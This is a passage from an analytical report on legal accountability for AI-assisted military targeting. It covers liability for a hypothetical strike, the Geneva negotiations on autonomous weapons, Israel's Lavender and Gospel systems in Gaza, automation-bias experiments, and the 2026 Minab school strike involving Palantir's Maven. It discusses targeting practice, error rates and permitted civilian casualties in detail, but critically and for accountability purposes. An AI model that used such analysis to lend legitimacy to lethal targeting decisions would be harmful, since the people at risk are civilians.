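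**The commander.** Each of the 200 nominations had a one in 20 chance of being wrong, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one error on the list was above 99.99 per cent. A prosecutor might argue that the commander was therefore virtually certain to hit civilian buildings, and so intended to hit them. This argument probably fails, because the commander aimed each strike at what he or she believed was a firing position. Accepting it would also make almost every long air campaign a war crime, since human analysts choosing 200 targets will make some mistakes too.

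If analysts usually catch eight errors in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 87 per cent, but it stays above 99.99 per cent if they approve everything after a glance. A commander who knows that the analysts aren't really checking is much closer to recklessness than one who has good reason to rely on them.

The overall error rate may also understate the risk for a particular type of building. Suppose 20 of the 200 buildings were farm buildings with generators, and the tool was wrong about eight of those but only two of the other 180. The overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but for these farm buildings it is 40 per cent. A commander who knew this and approved the farmhouse without an extra check knowingly took a serious risk. A court applying the protocol's standard could well convict, while a conviction at the ICC would be doubtful. The case would be stronger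 if the commander had already learned that the barn was a mistake.

Command responsibility adds little here. If the analyst committed no crime, the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

A procurement official does not commit a war crime by buying a tool with a 5 per cent error rate. To convict the official of assisting a war crime under the Rome Statute, prosecutors would need to prove that there was such a crime and that the official acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Gaeta, as quoted by Bo, suggests that individuals who seriously violate the duty of weapons review might be criminally responsible, but that depends on reading Article 36 as a duty of individuals as well as states. An official who concealed the farm-building figures would be more likely to face charges under national law.

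To convict a developer, prosecutors would also have to prove purpose, and they would have to connect one engineer's work to the farmhouse. That may be difficult if several companies labelled the data and trained the model, perhaps before the war began. An engineer who carelessly labelled farm generators as military equipment was negligent but did not knowingly assist a crime. Liability is more realistic for someone who adjusted the tool during the fighting, knowing that the army was using it to attack civilians, although the ICC would still require proof of purpose.

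The analysts and the commander are organs of the state, so the strike is clearly attributable to it. Whether the state breached IHL depends on what it knew and what checks were feasible. Suppose the test centre reported the 40 per cent figure, the procurement office filed the report, and nobody sent it to the commander. Each person may have been only slightly careless, but the state had the information and failed to use it to verify the target. The case for state responsibility would then be strong, even if no individual had committed a war crime. If the army had shared the figures and checked the farmhouse properly, the strike might have been a lawful mistake, and the relatives would be paid only if a scheme provided compensation without fault.

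If the army was serving in an EU-led operation, the EU's commander may have approved the list while the report stayed in a national ministry. The relatives would then need documents from both to show who could have prevented the strike.

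## The chain of command in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. They held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which diplomats, lawyers and officers speak for their governments. This group produced the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", which EU ministers put into their text on defence funding in June 2026.

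### The guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, two of which deal directly with responsibility. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The other requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons in accordance with international law, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

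Most of this was already in international law. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to be under a command that is responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct. A government with a regular army could therefore accept the principle without changing anything. This probably helps explain why governments that disagreed about almost everything else could adopt it.

The principles are not binding. They rule out blaming the machine for an attack, but they do not specify who in the chain of command must answer for it, what that person must know about the target, or whether he or she must be able to stop the attack.

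### Responsibility in the draft text

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In March 2026 delegations debated the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Its fifth section covers responsibility.

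| Paragraph | Main content | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions | Accept no excuse based on the software's behaviour, at any stage of the weapon's life |
| 2 | States "must ensure individual accountability", including through a responsible chain of human command and control | Put each weapon under commanders whom it can identify, discipline and prosecute |
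| 3 | States "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training | Pay for usable controls, written procedures and courses on the weapon's limits |
| 4 | States must prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction | Pass and enforce laws, which may also apply to company staff |
| 5 | States must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents | Set up an inquiry procedure and act on its findings |

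The draft's first paragraph holds the same three parties responsible as the European Parliament did in 2021, but only for their decisions, whereas MEPs had included accidental effects. Under the draft, a soldier who did everything properly would therefore not be responsible if the weapon malfunctioned.

The second paragraph is the most demanding. "Individual accountability" can only mean that human beings are accountable, so a ministry could not comply by designating itself, as the European Defence Agency's white paper allows. Read strictly, the paragraph goes further than criminal law, which often holds no individual guilty for an honest mistake. But the duty applies only "in accordance with" a state's obligations under IHL, so a government could argue that it already does enough. A more useful reading is that an officer must at least explain the decision to a board of inquiry, whether or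 not a prosecutor brings charges.

Such a board would need records, but the draft does not mention logs. An earlier version called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of this wording. The terms were back in the draft by September 2026, and a United Nations transcript records Mexico's delegate welcoming them as a basis for both human control and accountability.

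### The chain of command as a form of control

The third section of the GGE on LAWS draft also includes a responsible chain of command, but for a different purpose. Paragraph 6 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures states should take to ensure this, beginning with a responsible chain of command and control in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

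Suppose a brigade commander sends 20 drones to destroy tanks in a valley over the next six hours. The second paragraph on responsibility would require little more than a commander who is known and subject to military law. Paragraph 7 asks for much more:

- A human must assess whether the drones' way of identifying, selecting and attacking tanks would be lawful in that valley.
- The commander must restrict the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
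- The drones must not be able to change their mission significantly by themselves, for instance by adding lorries to their targets.
- Someone must be able to switch the drones off in time, or they must deactivate or destroy themselves.
- The drones must stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

If a drone then hits a farmer's tractor, an inquiry can ask who set each limit and why. This makes the list far more useful for accountability than the phrase about the chain of command alone. But it is still only a list of things that states "should" do, and it leaves open when the human has to make the legal assessment. A commander could make it at dawn, and the drone could still attack after refugees enter the valley at noon.

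International lawyers disagree about whether an assessment at dawn is enough. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon is about to attack, so nobody can finish verifying the target when activating the weapon. If so, either a supervisor must finish the verification during the mission or the commander is leaving part of a legal duty to the drones.

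### The last week of drafting

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows that much of the argument concerned the order of a few words. The chair had proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The Greek delegate also wanted them to exercise that control under a human chain of command.

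The change matters because, if only the judgement has to be human, "control" may consist of a timer or an electronic fence built into the weapon. Britain's delegate made a similar argument, that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

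According to another United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and explained the changes. The chair had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters, a change Austria and Brazil regretted. Two later paragraphs now took more account of differences in national obligations, and the chair had shortened one to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Judging by the chair's description, these were probably the paragraphs on suppressing violations and investigating incidents. Armenia's delegate welcomed that the draft still contained a responsible human chain of command and control.

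The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The source for these remarks, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, is also an automatic transcript.

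According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said just before the adoption that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct human control.

The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Software that only recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside its scope, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

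However, the article notes that the wording is based on what a combination of weapons and components can do. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program may validate it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination may change from one strike to the next. If the sensor belongs to the Dutch air force and the missile battery to the German army, a single attack involves two national chains of command, and a commander may not know in advance which foreign components will contribute to it.

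### The European position

The European Union (2025) set out its joint position in a working paper dated 24 November 2025, submitted with Norway, Ukraine and six other European countries. The EU demands that humans retain context-appropriate judgement and control over lethal autonomous weapons, and that human beings "remain accountable for decisions over the use of force". An organisation cannot meet the second demand, so EU diplomats in Geneva are closer to Parliament than to the European Defence Agency on who must be accountable.

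The paper also supports a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit weapons they cannot use in compliance with IHL and regulate all others. This is narrower than the ban Parliament called for, because states could regulate a weapon with little human control instead of prohibiting it.

France and Germany have promoted this approach since 2021, but they emphasise different things. According to the Lieber Institute, Germany derives meaningful human control directly from IHL and wants it in both a weapon's design and its use. France would ban weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would allow "partially autonomous" weapons if people exercise enough control over the weapon's life cycle, including when they program it and set the limits of its mission. The Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic, central and eastern European states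 rely more on operational context and existing legal mechanisms. Austria, Belgium and Ireland have pressed hardest for a binding protocol.

The EU ministers' test for defence funding looks like the French formula, but without human control. The ministers would therefore demand less of the companies they fund than the EU demands of other governments in Geneva.

In September 2025 France, Germany and 37 other parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, more than 70 states had done so by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the convention. Britain did not join the 2025 statement. Like the United States, it considers existing IHL and national measures adequate.

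### Voluntary declarations

The United States preferred its own voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The revised declaration states that military AI needs to be accountable, including through its use in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control", which is nearly the Geneva wording except that "human" comes earlier.

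The declaration is broader than the Geneva draft because it covers all military AI, including software that recommends targets. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and people who use or approve a system should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. But it does not prohibit any weapon or set a minimum level of human control over an attack. States that endorse it promise to supervise their AI responsibly and judge their own compliance.

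A separate series of conferences, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in 2023. The Blueprint for Action from the second conference, in Seoul in 2024, repeats that responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines. More than 60 countries signed it, including the United States but not China, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments drew up voluntary principles that included clear chains of command and control. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed them, far fewer than in Seoul, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

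### Whether a chain of command is enough

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons using AI. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States also opposes new binding rules.

Singapore and Britain made a better case for caution, although neither rejected the draft. In the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate cites air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. A rule requiring control throughout the operation would either outlaw such systems or put a person at a console who would be blamed for the outcome without being able to change it. Armed forces exercise control earlier, when they design, test and restrict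 the weapon. Britain's delegate adds, fairly, that focusing on responsibility at one point in the life cycle could miss other controls that keep an attack lawful.

Panama's delegate argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon violates international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise holds that meaningful accountability requires meaningful control. It also observes that chains of command are always human, so adding the word "human" changes nothing.

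In the case of the valley, the commander can explain why he or she released the drones but perhaps not why one of them attacked the tractor. Criminal liability depends largely on what a person knew, so a court may be unable to convict anyone even when every post in the chain of command is filled.

The ICRC took a position between the two sides. Its delegate agreed that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but said it does require humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. This largely answers Singapore's argument. A ship's gun set to fire only at fast incoming missiles over open sea has predictable effects even though nobody approves each shot, and the captain can reasonably answer for them. A commander who releases drones over a crowded town and lets software choose the targets is in a very different position.

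The ICRC regards control over effects as part of existing law, so its dispute with the sceptics is mainly about whether governments must accept a common reading of that law. It considers all the measures in the draft necessary, while Canada's delegate did not regard them as "existing or cumulative obligations". If each state decides for itself what control means, as Russia proposes, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging a commander. A shared list of required limits would provide one, so the case for new rules is stronger than the case for relying on the chain of command alone.

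### The November 2026 conference

The parties met for the convention's Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that little of the proposal was left by Saturday morning.

By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. By Friday afternoon the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by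 half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this, according to the legal news service JURIST, and will then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

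The Swiss have a point, because after more than ten years of discussions governments now have a text to write. But the mandate does not settle the question of accountability. It does not mention prohibitions and restrictions, so the EU's two-tier approach has no secure place in it. The experts could produce a treaty that makes control over a weapon's effects a legal condition for using it, or a document that recommends a responsible chain of command and leaves the rest to each army. They also have to decide whether "individual accountability" requires a state to identify a person after every unlawful strike, and whether anyone outside the army will see the results of an investigation. Russia or the United States can veto strict rules on these questions even if most governments want them.

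Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the largest military powers would probably stay out. EU governments can also act sooner on their own spending. Together with the European Parliament, they can restore the requirement of meaningful human control to the 2028 funding rules without Russian or American consent.

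## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and the evidence on human review

The Geneva draft would not cover Israel's use of the Lavender program in Gaza, one of the best-documented cases of software picking out people to attack. Israeli officers formally approved the targets, so Lavender is a decision-support system.

Most of the detail comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published jointly by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. All six spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

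### How Lavender scored people

According to +972 Magazine, the IDF bombed militants in their homes in earlier wars only if they were senior, and officers first cross-checked the evidence on each one. After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used software to find them.

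Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, so it could look for similar people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A separate Washington Post investigation, published in December 2024, found that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone number or address, or appeared in Hamas files. Some of these signs become less informative in a war, when many civilians also flee their homes and swap phones.

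Someone has to set the score above which a person goes on a target list. "B.", a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that the list had peaked at 37,000 people but that the number changed with the threshold. On days when targets ran short, he said, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The figure of 37,000 therefore depended on the army's settings and definitions, and is not a count of Hamas fighters.

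The error rate of about 10 per cent has a similar weakness. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. But errors usually become more common as the threshold falls, so a sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to the accuracy of the names that a lower one would add.

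A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when they entered their family homes. The sources said the army attacked people at home because they were easier to locate there. Against junior militants, the army used unguided bombs, which usually destroyed the whole house and killed the people inside.

### Approval as a formality

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

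One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The Washington Post gives a range of three minutes to five hours for checking a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. At five hours per name, the full list would have taken 185,000 hours. All of the roughly 300 soldiers in the army's target centre would have needed more than seven weeks of daily 12-hour shifts, doing nothing else. Commanders who demanded thousands of new targets within days had therefore already decided, in effect, that most of them would get only a brief check.

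The officer's approval also depended on an assessment of civilian harm. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that, in the first weeks, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It accepted more than 100 expected civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and extended the home tracking to everyone on them some weeks later. Because these accounts differ, it is unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

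### The Israeli military's account

The Guardian published the IDF's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. They say analysts must verify each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm in every case. They also deny using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and deny having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

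The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decision. He may have been describing a different tool, but the sources attribute the same method to Lavender.

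The two accounts of human review are easier to reconcile, because the IDF mostly describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent check of every name and still end up with 20-second approvals if nobody defines an adequate check or gives officers time to carry one out.

### Later findings

In December 2024 the New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reports that verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled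 any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Washington Post reports a similar decline in standards. The IDF had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. According to a soldier, poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person confirmed that at times soldiers had to establish only that the target was male.

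Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the account of 20-second approvals probably incorrect and attribute the way the IDF used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, which supports the point about commanders but also describes attacks without any corroboration. The fairest reading is that some units checked carefully and others barely checked. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems, although the evidence suggests that speed mattered more than accuracy.

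Officers also relied on software to estimate civilian harm. According to Kingsley, the IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers usually assumed that the people in a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. On 16 November 2023 the air force struck a house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. The neighbourhood was largely empty, so this method would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people inside. Two surviving brothers said that 52 relatives were sheltering there and that at least 42 died.

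Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations, which risked violations of IHL. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish between findings from software and findings from people. Senior commanders may therefore not have known when they were relying on such tools, in which case they had no reason to ask about error rates.

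By December 2024, according to Kingsley, nobody had faced charges over the air campaign. The IDF had dismissed two officers for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and a military panel was examining hundreds of other strikes. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions.

Kurz (2026), in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, interviews Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither source is a court ruling, but Ben Daniel's argument identifies a real danger in formal approval. An officer's signature on every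 name makes each strike look considered, even if the officer checked only that the target was a man.

### Who decided

The officer who approved a name was the last of several people whose choices led to the strike.

| Choice | Who reportedly made it | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters | Military leadership, on 7 October | Tens of thousands of possible targets | Kingsley; +972 Magazine |
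| Choose the training data | Military data scientists | More civilians with high scores | +972 Magazine |
| Accept the lists without a check of the intelligence | "The army", after the sample check | Approvals in about 20 seconds | +972 Magazine |
| Lower the score threshold | Unclear | More names, including police officers | +972 Magazine |
| Set the permitted civilian harm | Military leadership, on 7 October | Up to 20 civilians at risk per strike | Kingsley |
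| Add names to the home-tracking system | Relatively junior officers | About 1,200 additions by one officer in a day | +972 Magazine |
| Approve a name | Intelligence officer | Permission to bomb, subject to the harm estimate | +972 Magazine |

A simple calculation suggests that the person who set the civilian casualty limit had more influence on the outcome than the person who approved the names. Suppose the army plans 100 strikes on junior militants, with a limit of 20 civilians per strike, and the software has misidentified ten of the targets. If an officer spots every mistake and cancels those ten strikes, the other 90 may still put up to 1,800 civilians at risk. If the officer spots nothing but a senior commander halves the limit, the 100 strikes may put up to 1,000 civilians at risk, as well as the ten misidentified men. These figures are maximums, not estimates of deaths.

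The IDF later lowered the limit. Kingsley reports that from 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes on such militants. Senior commanders could therefore change the risk to civilians by order, without changing the software or the officers who approved the names.

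Junior officers also made some of the important choices. The officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system said he did so "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered it a serious decision and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". An inquiry limited to generals would therefore miss decisions like his.

In 2021 the European Parliament wanted the human responsible for a decision to be identifiable. In Gaza an investigator could meet that demand by naming the officer who approved the target, but this would not explain why the man was on the list or why the army accepted the risk to his neighbours. The limit on civilian harm came in a written order with a date and time, so an investigator should be able to trace the people behind it. Changes to the threshold for listing someone are harder to trace, because B. did not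 say who authorised them.

The approving officer still bears some responsibility. B. knew about the errors, although how much a known error rate matters legally depends on what else an officer knew and could check. The army did not require him to look at the underlying intelligence, but the sources do not suggest that it forbade him to. He said his superiors shouted at the officers for more targets, which makes his failure easier to understand but does not excuse it.

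### Experiments on following machine advice

Automation bias may help explain the short approvals. Researchers have tested how readily people follow a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, but few experiments have involved soldiers.

The largest early experiment with a military task is a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked participants to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft, for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.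 The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures measure reliance on advice rather than mistakes, because changing an answer was often correct.

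Participants changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often if they had read that the AI adviser's algorithm was well tested. In harder rounds, the rate rose by about 3.5 points. Those rounds combined less time with a worse view and always came last, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. People who had got every practice round right followed AI advice less often than those who had got every one wrong.

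In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

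Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This second finding is doubtful. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice.

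The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. This is encouraging for armies that give their officers test results. But the label described the adviser in general, so the experiment does not show how officers would react to confidence scores for individual targets, such as those Lavender produced.

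The researchers suggest that military education made the difference, which is plausible, but the study did not assign people to training at random. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI, and took part three years after the civilians. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical adjustment covers only some of these differences.

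How work is organised may matter as much as training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures make users check a system's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust. For instance, an army could have an analyst assess the evidence on a person before seeing the software's score.

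They also cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more errors of this kind with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. B.'s account fits this pattern. He said his unit checked Lavender's results more carefully at first and stopped when the system proved right most of the time.

### From the laboratory to the war

The experiments probably overstate how well people would review AI advice when approving a strike, because that task differs from identifying an aircraft in a survey. The advice in the survey was wrong half the time, which gave participants good reason to question it, while Lavender was reportedly right nine times in ten. Participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, but an officer cannot tell from a man's voice whether he belongs to Hamas. Survey participants also had not lost friends that week and had no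 superior demanding more targets. The cadets had not yet served as officers.

The experiments also tested whether people choose to follow a machine, but according to +972 Magazine's sources, officers in Gaza had to treat Lavender's identification of a militant essentially as an order. An officer who complies may have no bias, and training him to be sceptical would change little unless his superiors allowed him to reject names. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with the operator.

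Defenders of AI targeting reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. B. made a similar argument about Gaza, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

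This is a serious argument, because anger and exhaustion distort judgement. But to show that Lavender was safer than unaided analysts, the IDF would need to compare the system's 90 per cent accuracy with theirs under the same pressure. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. Machine and human failures can also combine, as Horowitz and Kahn show with two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated identification contributed to both, along with a practice of defaulting to its automatic settings.

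Even if the software were as accurate as human analysts, it would be less safe because it produces far more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to find about 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel generated 100 a day. If one in ten targets were wrong with either method, analysts would produce five wrong targets a year and the software ten a day. To give each target as much scrutiny as before, an army would need many more analysts or far fewer strikes, and the officer who approves the names does not have the authority to order either.

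## The 2026 school strike in Minab and the search for who was responsible

American commanders also had to choose between speed and scrutiny when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning a missile, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had not published its findings and the public did not know who had approved the strike.

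### What happened at the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and posted on social media.

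The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning of the strike in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and school staff in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The attack came around 10:45, while pupils were still waiting. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, but it is unclear how many hit the school.

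Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some outlets gave that figure as the number of children killed. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that in April the prosecutor in Minab put the total at 156, including 73 boys and 47 girls. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, later identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Boys and girls studied at the school in separate rooms, though many reports call it a girls' school.

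### Maven and the pace of the war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence in one program. Staff use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. People still approve the targets, so Maven is a decision-support system.

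Language models work alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, made by the company Anthropic, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer declared under oath in June that a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had supported Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

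*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. According to Just Security, the first day's figure was ten times what staff could process before Maven.

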